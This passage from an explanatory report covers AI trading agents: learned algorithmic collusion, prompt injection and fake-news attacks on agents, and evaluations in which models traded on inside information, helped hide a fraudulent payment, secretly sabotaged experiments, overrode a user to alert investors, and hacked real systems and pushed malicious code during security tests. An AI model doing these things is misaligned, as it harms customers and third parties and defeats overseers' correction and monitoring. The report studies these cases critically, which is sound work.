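| 400 | 400 | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |

Both do best together if they buy 300 each, which is what a cartel would choose. But each can then gain $200 by buying 400, so competition leads them to 400 each. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the programs' profit falls between these two results:

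degree of collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A profit of $1,750 each would score (1,750 − 1,600) ÷ (1,800 − 1,600) = 0.75. When there was little random trading, the programs in the simulation reached about 0.75 and earned profits about 10% above the competitive level. The extra profit comes from the people who trade with them. In the example, full collusion means that investors sell a contract that is about to pay $112 for $106 instead of $108.

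### What the programs observe and learn

Each program uses Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. It observes the last round's price and true value, and the current value. It keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each order size is in each situation. With 31 price levels, ten possible values in each of the two rounds and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries.

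After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

At first the program mostly picks order sizes at random, but over time it increasingly picks the size with the highest estimate. It has no information about who else is trading or how the market maker sets prices, and its only goal is its own profit.

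Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. The programs colluded across a wide range of market conditions, for two quite different reasons.

### Punishing an aggressive rival

A program that buys 400 contracts when its rival buys 300 earns an extra $200 once. If both then buy 400 for the next two rounds, it earns $200 less in each of them than if it had stayed at 300. If the rival reliably responds like this, buying 400 leaves the program $200 worse off overall.

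The rival can't see the order, but it can compare the last price with the last value. If the contract was worth $112 and the price was $106, both programs probably bought 300. A price of $107 suggests somebody bought more. Economists call this kind of plan a price-trigger strategy, because a price beyond some threshold triggers the punishment.

Q-learning programs don't reason about threats, so they must arrive at the pattern by trial and error. Large orders look best at first because they do well against a rival that is trading at random. Both programs then settle on large orders, prices move close to the true value, and the estimated payoffs of large orders fall to the competitive level. By experimenting occasionally, the programs find that a small order now earns more after a round in which the price moved only moderately. When both place small orders in response, the next price also moves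 only moderately, so they keep placing small orders. After a big price move, large orders are still the best choice, and this works as the punishment.

To test whether this was happening, Dou and colleagues waited until the programs had finished learning, then added an unexpected random order that pushed the price against them. An order about 0.25% the size of a program's usual trade didn't change what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made them trade aggressively in the following round, and by similar amounts. Some of the aggressive trading continued for another round before the programs became cautious again. The programs punished each other even though neither had moved the price, because they couldn't tell from the price who had.

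The researchers found stronger evidence when they stopped the programs from observing the last price. The degree of collusion fell to zero, so the extra profit in this market depended on the programs' ability to monitor each other through the price.

Informed traders can monitor each other through prices only if there is little random trading and there are many price-based investors. When there are few such investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the true value from the orders it receives. Informed traders must then be cautious anyway to avoid revealing what they know, and they can tell little from the price about whether a rival has traded more aggressively than usual.

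### A shared bias towards caution

The punishments disappeared once random trading obscured the price signal, as Dou and colleagues' theory predicts. But the programs still earned more than competitive profits because of a flaw in how they learn.

A random $10 price swing can cost a program with 400 contracts $4,000 and a program with 300 contracts $3,000. Gains of the same size are equally likely, so luck should cancel out in the long run, but the program reacts differently to gains and losses. After a lucky gain, it overestimates the profitability of the large order, uses it again and soon corrects the estimate. After a heavy loss, it underestimates that profitability and stops using the large order, so it rarely gets the experience needed to correct the mistake.

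Over many rounds, the programs discard aggressive orders that would have paid well. A program with this bias would lose out to a more aggressive rival, but when both programs have it, each benefits from the other trading cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence".

Because random trading weakens punishment but strengthens the bias, the programs colluded most when it was either very low or very high, and less in between. The two kinds of collusion respond differently to other changes as well:

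| | Punishment through prices | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little random trading and many price-based investors | Much random trading, or few price-based investors |
| More random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Programs care less about future profit | Less collusion | Little change |
| More informed traders | Less collusion | Less collusion |

Prices were less accurate under both. In the earlier example, the price stops $6 short of the true value under full collusion and $4 short under competition. Dou and colleagues also measure how much information reaches the market by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of random ones. Orders three quarters as large have 0.75² = 0.56 times the variance, so full collusion would cut this measure by 44%. Liquidity was also lower, meaning the market maker had to take more of each random order onto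 its own books.

### Moving prices too far

Collusion of this kind keeps prices from moving as far as they should. An informed trader can also profit by pushing prices too far if other investors, known as positive-feedback investors, buy because prices have risen. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), which features Dou and Goldstein, introduces newer research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors.

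In a simple case, the speculators' profit would come from trend-followers who overpay. An asset is worth $100 and there is no news. Speculators buy 400 contracts at an average of $102, which raises the price to $104. Trend-followers see the rise and buy another 400 at an average of $106, which raises the price to $108. The speculators then sell their 400 contracts, also at an average of $106, and make $1,600.

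Coordination matters because the speculators also compete to sell first. If two of them hold 200 contracts each, the first to sell receives an average of $107 and the second only $105. Each wants to sell before the other, but if they both sell too soon, the trend-followers never enter the market. Learning to wait is much the same problem as learning to buy 300 contracts when buying 400 would earn more today.

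Such a scheme differs from spoofing like Sarao's because every order is real and the speculators risk their own money. If the trend-followers don't buy, the speculators have to sell at a loss or hold contracts they overpaid for.

In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to financial stability, imagined a trading program called "Flo" that ignores what assets are worth and predicts what other traders will do. If Flo predicts that a fund will keep selling a share that is already cheap, it sells too, which drives the price further from the share's value. Flo might eventually find that unstable markets are the most profitable and learn to amplify any shock. Nobody would notice this on a normal day, because there would be no shock to amplify.

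Hall presents Flo as a thought experiment. But as he points out, human traders already have the same incentive, and rules against market abuse exist to restrain them.

### How far do the simulations apply to real markets?

The objection that drew most attention concerned the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) complained that Dou and colleagues' paper used variants of the word 322 times while denying any agreement or intent, and asked, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour: the traders earn more than they would in competition, and each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating from the shared pattern of trading. They accept that the learning bias might not count as collusion under the definition used in the earlier pricing research. Brown's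 complaint is stronger in that case, because a program that has failed to learn isn't cooperating with anybody, though investors on the other side of the trade still get the same bad price.

Learning also took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. If each round lasted a millisecond, 20 million would fit into a single trading day, but 50 billion would take more than eight years. No firm would let a program trade at random with real money for that long.

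Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first. All 1,000 runs of one of the paper's experiments took at most six hours on a cluster with 400 processor cores. Newer learning methods may need far fewer rounds. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work in which one such method reached above-competitive prices much sooner than Q-learning, although that work studied product pricing. However, rival firms would train their programs separately, so the programs couldn't adapt to each other during simulated training. A program that expects caution may then meet one that learned to be aggressive.

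The main experiments also had only two informed traders. Adding more reduced the degree of collusion, as it usually does among people. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the prize grows. With two traders, full collusion in the example raises profits by 12.5%. With n traders, the ratio of cartel profit to competitive profit is

(n + 1)² ÷ 4n

which is about 2 for six traders. Six firms would thus have much more to gain from colluding than two, even if they managed only part of it. Some real markets are that concentrated, at least in some activities: six firms won 82% of the speed races that Aquilina and colleagues counted in London. Those firms were racing to react to public prices, so the figure doesn't show how many traders share the same private information.

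New competitors are probably a bigger obstacle. The simulated market has a fixed set of informed traders. In the example, a third trader who also knew the contract was worth $112 would see the price stuck at $106 and buy 300 contracts. The price would rise to $109, the newcomer would make $900, and each colluding program's profit would drop from $1,800 to $900. Collusion would last only where outsiders can't easily get the same information.

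Other simplifications seem to matter less. The results held when the programs learned at different speeds and when the market maker was also a learning program. Letting the programs observe more of the past strengthened price-trigger collusion.

It is also uncertain how many firms use programs like these. Hall cites a survey by the Dutch markets regulator, which found that firms trading with their own money mostly used simple statistical methods to predict prices, though most saw promise in reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues point to an SEC-approved order type at Nasdaq that uses reinforcement learning. The experiments are weak evidence about the language-model agents that brokers now connect to customers' accounts, because those agents don't normally retrain themselves after every trade and most trade too little to move prices.

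All of this evidence comes from theory and simulation. Hall said in 2024 that he was describing possible future uses of AI, not anything he saw in the market. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. That answer concerned threats to the whole financial system, but a few firms could overcharge other investors for years without creating such a threat.

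Learned collusion would also be hard to detect. Because Dou and colleagues set the asset's value, they can calculate that competition would have produced a profit of $1,600. But a regulator looking at real trades doesn't know what each firm believed the asset was worth. A firm that bought 300 contracts instead of 400 may have been colluding, unsure of its forecast, or short of cash.

### Laws that look for agreement or intent

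Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, also covers collusion in financial markets. According to Dou and colleagues, enforcement relies on finding explicit communication or other evidence of a shared intention. If two traders had agreed in a chat room to buy only 300 contracts each, their messages would prove it. Two Q-learning programs leave no such messages, and an investigator who obtained the code would find an instruction to maximise profit and a table of 46,500 numbers, none of which is a plan to punish anyone. When the collusion comes from the learning bias, the programs don't use punishment at all.

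Intent is just as much a problem in manipulation cases. Spoofing is illegal because the trader intends to cancel the order. If a program learned on its own to profit by misleading other traders, its developer might truthfully say that nobody intended it.

Hall proposes holding people responsible for what their programs do. He notes that UK regulators already expect trading managers to meet conduct rules, and he argues that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one should answer for the difference in how it behaves. Ren and colleagues note that the EU's securities regulator similarly holds firms fully responsible for their algorithms, even those they buy from others.

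This works best when the conduct is clearly forbidden. If a program floods the market with false orders, its manager can't escape responsibility by blaming the program. Collusion is harder to address, because each firm could show that its program traded for its own profit without contacting anyone. Traders have no general duty to buy as much as they profitably can, so a manager can be responsible for everything a program did without having broken a rule.

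Hall also suggests training programs on the regulators' rule book, much as Anthropic trains its models on a written "constitution". He adds that firms would have to test whether a program had learned to comply or was "just not getting caught". A language model can read a rule book, but for a Q-learning program someone would have to turn each rule into a limit or a penalty, and it is hard to see how to penalize collusion. Punishing small orders, for example, would push firms to take more risk.

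Regulators have become more open about such gaps. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In November, Hall warned again that autonomous trading agents could collude, and added that they could make prices more volatile and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

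Regulators can avoid the problem of intent by examining how programs behave. Hall wants firms to test their programs in simulated markets alongside other learning programs. In those simulations, a regulator could disturb the price and see whether the programs retaliate, as Dou and colleagues did. This could expose price-trigger strategies before a program trades with real money. It would not detect the shared bias, which involves no retaliation, so the tester would also have to compare the programs' profits with those expected under competition.

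## What happens when an AI agent is deceived or exceeds its instructions?

Crowding and collusion can happen while every agent does what its owner intended. An agent can also act against its owner's wishes, either because an outsider has corrupted what it reads or because the agent exceeds its limits. A deceived agent may be following all its instructions, so stricter instructions won't protect it, while an agent that ignores its instructions can do harm even with accurate information.

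### Why planted text works

Conventional software usually keeps commands separate from data. If someone types "delete all accounts" into a bank's surname box, a well-built program stores the words as a surname. A language model receives one stretch of text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page a tool has fetched. Developers label these parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than text from a web page. This training makes a model less likely to obey instructions on the page, but it may still obey them.

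In prompt injection, someone plants commands in text that an agent will read. Suppose a customer asks an agent to read what people are writing about a mining company and to buy 100 shares if opinions are good. One comment on the page tells AI systems to buy 5,000. A person would ignore it, but the agent may treat it as part of the task. The customer then gets a bad summary if the agent can only report back, or 5,000 shares if it can place orders. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which planted commands still worked on models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations.

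Planted text can also do damage without containing a command. A trading agent is supposed to act on news, so a convincing fake can mislead it even when it is working as designed. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), which covers about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 shares, fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for attacks on the agent's controls. The fakes worked because they had signs of credibility that real news also has. The study concludes that no filter can tell the two apart from the text alone, so a defence has to check where a report came from.

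### False news in trading tests

Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which altering one day's headlines, in ways a reader would be unlikely to notice, reduced annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and 17.70 points in the worst case. On a $10,000 account, that is an average loss of $367 and a worst-case loss of $1,770 relative to the unaltered result. The alterations also fooled FinBERT, a small language model that rates the mood of financial text, 67% or 99% of the time, depending on the type of change. FinBERT is much weaker than the models that brokers now connect to accounts, so these rates may not apply to them.

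Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, tested subtler fakes. They took real news and changed a detail that matters to a trader, such as a figure, a cause or the direction of a trend. An agent traded bitcoin on 60 days of data from March and April 2023, with new fakes every day. Fakes made up 69% of the news items that the agent retrieved. Ren and colleagues describe the 69% as the share of fakes that reached a decision, which would be a different measure. The fakes changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.7%).

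| News the agent could read | Decisions changed | Return over 60 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real news only | – | 23.5% |
| Real news and the new fakes | 16 of 60 | 22.3% |
| Real news and fakes from three general-purpose methods | 9 to 13 of 60 | 39.9% to 52.7% |
| Real news, the new fakes and a summary of past prices | 11 of 60 | 32.3% |

The returns from 60 days of bitcoin trading prove little, since three kinds of fake news left the agent richer than real news did, presumably by luck. The number of changed decisions is better evidence, but it probably overstates what an outsider could achieve, because Liu and colleagues also altered the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Without that step, the fake news changed 14 decisions. Some of the changes may also be random, since agents often choose differently when they face the same situation twice.

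The summary of past prices helped because the agent could compare each story with what the market had been doing. If a report describes a collapse in demand but the price hasn't moved, the report may be false. It may also be true and very new, which is when acting on it would be most profitable. An agent that relies on past prices therefore loses some of the advantage of reading the news.

An agent with a memory can keep acting on a fake headline after it is removed from the news feed, because the agent has stored the conclusion it drew. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. On day one, an agent reads an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia's shares and stores the conclusion that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day three and another 1,000 on day five. When a loss prompts a review on day nine, the reviewer has to trace both purchases back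 to one line of text.

Attackers may not need to change any facts to manipulate an agent. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which a rival changed only how market data appeared on the page, leaving the numbers intact, and the agent's pricing still shifted.

People also fall for false news, as they did with the false tweet of 2013. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a US technology company, in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena showed that release to three models from 2026, and all three sold their entire holding. This suggests that a hoax from 2000 would still work, and that anyone who had bet on a fall in the share price could profit from it, though it doesn't prove that agents are more gullible than human traders. Of the 15 published agent designs that Wang and Saxena examined, none both checks a report's origin and looks for confirmation elsewhere. A second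 source doesn't help if it repeats the same error, as with the false commentary that misled whole markets of simulated agents.

### Simulated insider trading and fraud

Insider trading is trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential or not to exploit it. In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran a simulation in which a language-model agent traded on inside information even though the researchers had explicitly told it that such trading was not approved. A team at the Bank of Italy at first failed to reproduce the result but later succeeded.

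In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) had language models play the chief executive of a financial firm who could take customers' money to repay the firm's debts. The title refers to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after misusing its customers' deposits. The models differed widely in how willing they were to take the money. They responded as economic theory predicts to changes in expected profit, risk appetite and regulation, but not to changes in the firm's governance, so a firm shouldn't assume that internal oversight deters a model as it would a manager.

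Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a related scenario that involves company fraud rather than trading. In this scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing his start-up and owes the remaining money to investors. The company's files list $217,342 in two accounts and a $35,000 payment to the founder.

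In one run, the founder told GPT-5.5 to notify 11 investors that $180,000 was left, a figure the company's lawyer had not approved, and it sent the notices. When an investor asked why the sum was so low, it drafted a reply that blamed closing costs and left out the $35,000 payment. It then deleted the payment from the list of assets at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes to make it look as if the board had approved the payment.

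In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice. In yet another, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer. It later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop acting. The investors would welcome the warning, but an agent that overrides its user when it suspects fraud will sometimes do so when it is wrong. If a brokerage customer's agent made that mistake, it would report or block a legal trade.

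Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models would secretly undermine their users. They placed each model in a simulated AI laboratory that planned an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although many interfered openly. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never hid its interference could still do so up to about 16% of the time, based on the researchers' 95% interval. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates don't show how often models interfere in ordinary work.

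Some newer models also break commercial rules in simulations. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices in a business test, though it had earlier called the practice unethical.

### Models in real systems during security tests

When Anthropic published simulations of this kind in 2025, it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. A year later, its models did real damage during tests. Anthropic disclosed three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) and later found a fourth. OpenAI had announced nine days before the first disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a case too, and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies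 in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had hacked three companies.

Anthropic's four cases all arose in exercises that one outside company had built. Each exercise gave a model a fictional target and asked it to retrieve a secret. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. The results varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.
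- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. They probably all belonged to security firms that examine new software on purpose, but the model also got into one firm's live database.

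Anthropic at first thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, but it changed its view in September after studying the records. Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw what the original had seen, one item at a time, and judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly recognised such evidence in only three instances, about 1% of its actions.

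The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the program, and added clues that the target was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 11% of replays without the clues and 88% with them. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays in both cases. It dropped the plan completely only when a line of text stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

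Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and treats them as misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers and users intended. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. That is reassuring about motives, but may matter little to a company that has lost its records. The biased reasoning could also undermine monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's account led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

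In one of the replay experiments, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 read, it stopped in 90% of replays. When the model had taken one more step since the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and after three steps it stopped in 40%. If trading agents behave similarly, a borrowing limit that the owner states once in the morning may have little effect after 50 trades.

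The absence of concealment applies only to those four cases. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran security tests with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model tried to get an uninvolved developer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press the developer and called the problem an "honest mistake" when a reviewer objected. The developer never accepted the code, and the institute found no real harm.

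Because of an error, the instructions for some of the institute's exercises prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried that solution anyway in seven of ten such runs. A trading agent would face a similar conflict if its owner demanded a 10% profit and set a risk limit that made that profit impossible.

These results may not apply directly to trading, because the models had orders to attack something and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks better training may explain part of the improvement. The UK institute found a similar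 improvement in its own tests, but cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

### What does money add to internet access?

Internet access lets an agent reach outside services, but many of them cost money. During its incident, Mythos 5 needed a paid service to continue. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials, but neither worked. It then found a free alternative. Lack of money slowed the model down but did not stop it, and an agent with funds would not have had to search.

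Mistakes and deception are also harder to undo when an agent handles money, and how much harder depends on who else controls the account. A broker can freeze a customer's account, and a mandate under the Agent Payments Protocol caps what an agent may spend. With bitcoin, anyone who has a wallet's secret key can spend its contents, and no bank can reverse the payment. If a planted message persuades an agent to pay a stranger in bitcoin, the loss is permanent. If the agent holds the only copy of the key, its owner can't take the money back without the agent's cooperation.

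Most agents that trade today don't have this kind of independence. On DX's memecoin platform, for example, an owner who disliked what an agent was doing could withdraw the money.

A more distant possibility is that an agent with its own funds pays for the computers it runs on and keeps running after its owner wants it to stop. The Mythos 5 case is weak evidence for this, because the model looked for money only to finish its task and didn't get any. A self-supporting agent would need a model that it can run on rented machines. Claude and GPT-6 run on computers that their developers control, so the developers could cut off an agent that used them, however much money it had. They couldn't do this to an agent running a model whose files anyone can download.

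The agent would also need a steady income, and trading looks like a poor source of it. The median account on the memecoin platform lost half its stake in three weeks. At that rate, an agent that started with $1,000 would have about $125 after nine weeks, before paying for computing. Selling services might work better, since connected models can already do some kinds of paid work well. An agent could conceivably support itself this way, but it would need customers and a way to receive their payments that nobody else can block.

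### How large is the risk now?

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, a research group that evaluates the risks of AI systems, reviewed that rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk from the company's models in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

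They also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

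The rating covers catastrophes, so it is of little use for judging smaller losses. It would not change if an agent emptied a customer's account after reading a fake headline, or borrowed more than its owner allowed.

A rating that rests on limited capabilities can also go out of date quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI systems will speed up AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

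## Does competition lead firms to deploy autonomous systems too early?

A company that finds a dangerous ability or undesirable behavior in a new model has to decide whether to release the model anyway. A release is too early if the likely harm outweighs the benefit of having the system sooner. Competition could lead a company to release a model too early even when its managers understand the danger, because a rival may take its customers while it waits.

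### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms have each built an agent that can trade from customers' accounts. Each can launch now or spend six months fixing faults. With invented figures in millions of dollars, the results are:

| First firm | Second firm | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Outsiders' loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waits | Waits | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Launches | Waits | 8 | 1 | 3 |
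| Waits | Launches | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Launches | Launches | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the second firm waits, the first earns 8 by launching and 5 by waiting. If the second firm launches, the first earns 3 by launching and 1 by waiting. Launching is better either way, and the second firm faces the same choice, so both launch. Each earns 3 instead of the 5 it would have earned if both had waited, and outsiders lose 6. The race for faster data links had the same structure, except that investors paid the same amount whatever the firms did.

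Now suppose each launch carries an expected liability of 4, for example a 10% chance of having to pay 40. Both firms then wait, because each does better by waiting whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, the firm earns 5 by waiting and 4 by launching. If the rival launches, the firm earns 1 by waiting and loses 1 by launching.

A smaller liability may not be enough to prevent an early launch. If liability is below 2, both firms still launch. Between 2 and 3, launching pays only if the rival waits, so one firm is likely to launch and the other to wait. A liability of exactly 3 compensates outsiders in full, but if the rival waits, a firm earns 5 whether it launches or waits. Full compensation only just removes the incentive to launch because much of the gain from launching first comes from the rival's customers, and outsiders' claims don't cover the rival's loss.

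*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI companies, which feel they must build and deploy quickly to survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that when one company announces a breakthrough, others rush out their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies rarely publish which planned tests they skipped.

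The argument depends on the numbers in the table. If a firm that launched second earned 4 instead of 1, waiting would be the better response to a rival's launch. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a country that wins the race to build AI as capable as people may lose control of what it has built. Once the payoffs include that risk, it is no longer true that racing is best whatever the other side does.

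### How careful should each competitor be?

In the game, a firm can only launch or wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

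A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care which team builds a safe AI when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × se/μ. It also runs an extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the two amounts are equal:

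se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and so cares less about the extra risk, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. Taking μ as 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
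|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When the importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

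Knowledge of rivals is dangerous because the leader can see how close the next team is. A team that leads by d can maintain a safety level of up to d/e before the second team finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. When e is 1, this limit equals the lead, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.1 if the lead does. Leads also tend to shrink as teams are added. When μ is 2, the average gap between the top two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

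This result seems to count against proposals for AI companies to share more about their progress. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has decided to publish how well its successive models predict text, as a possible common measure of when a company should stop for safety checks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each company would learn from such figures how close its rivals were. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, and companies that agreed to stop at a certain level would need to know whether the others had reached it. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes agreements harder.

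The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single winner, but several companies can sell trading agents at once. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although an agent that makes fewer mistakes may sell better. Finally, the winner suffers from any disaster it causes, so the model doesn't cover firms that profit while others bear the harm, as they do in the launch game.

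The effect of competition also depends on how long the race lasts. *To regulate or not* (2019) models development as a series of rounds in which safe work costs more and takes longer. In a short race, those who ignore safety win and society is worse off. In a long race, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, so a rule that slows everyone down can do harm. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a firm's position also influences its choices, since those who were losing ground made the unsafe ones.

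### Who can afford to wait for a person?

Human approval is a precaution that takes time, so firms that compete on speed have a reason to drop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns more generally that market competition could encourage programmers to loosen the restraints on AI systems.

Imagine two wholesalers whose agents search for surplus stock. Every day, both agents find the same 100 bargains at the same moment, each worth $20 in profit. An agent can buy in two seconds, but both firms make it wait 30 seconds for an employee's approval. Each firm gets about 50 bargains and earns $1,000. If one firm stops requiring approval, its agent gets all 100. Mistakes that an employee would have caught cost it $4 a purchase on average, but it still makes $1,600, while the other firm makes nothing. If the second firm also stops requiring approval, each makes $800.

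The firms could also reduce human approval to a formality gradually. One cuts the time for approval to 20 seconds, the other to 10, and so on until the employee only has time to click "yes". Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar "ratchet effect", in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others.

Competition leads firms to deploy autonomous systems too early only where agents compete for the same thing and the first to act gets it. A pension fund that sells bonds over several days loses little by waiting for a trader to approve each sale. Most customers of retail brokers aren't racing anyone either, and brokers have both loosened and tightened their approval rules.

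A firm can keep people involved without making the agent wait by having them check its actions afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described such a system for monitoring its models during training and testing. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

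Checking half an hour afterwards may be quick enough for a research project, but a trading firm that lost money as fast as Knight Capital did would lose more than $300 million in that time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A rival that skipped the monitoring could run six agents with the computing needed to run five with it.

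### What companies and their staff have said

Some AI companies' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI also wrote that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

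A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous tool prevents less harm when a similar one is already on sale. But the clause lets the least careful company lower the standard for others, and each company may tend to judge a rival's safeguards as weaker than its own.

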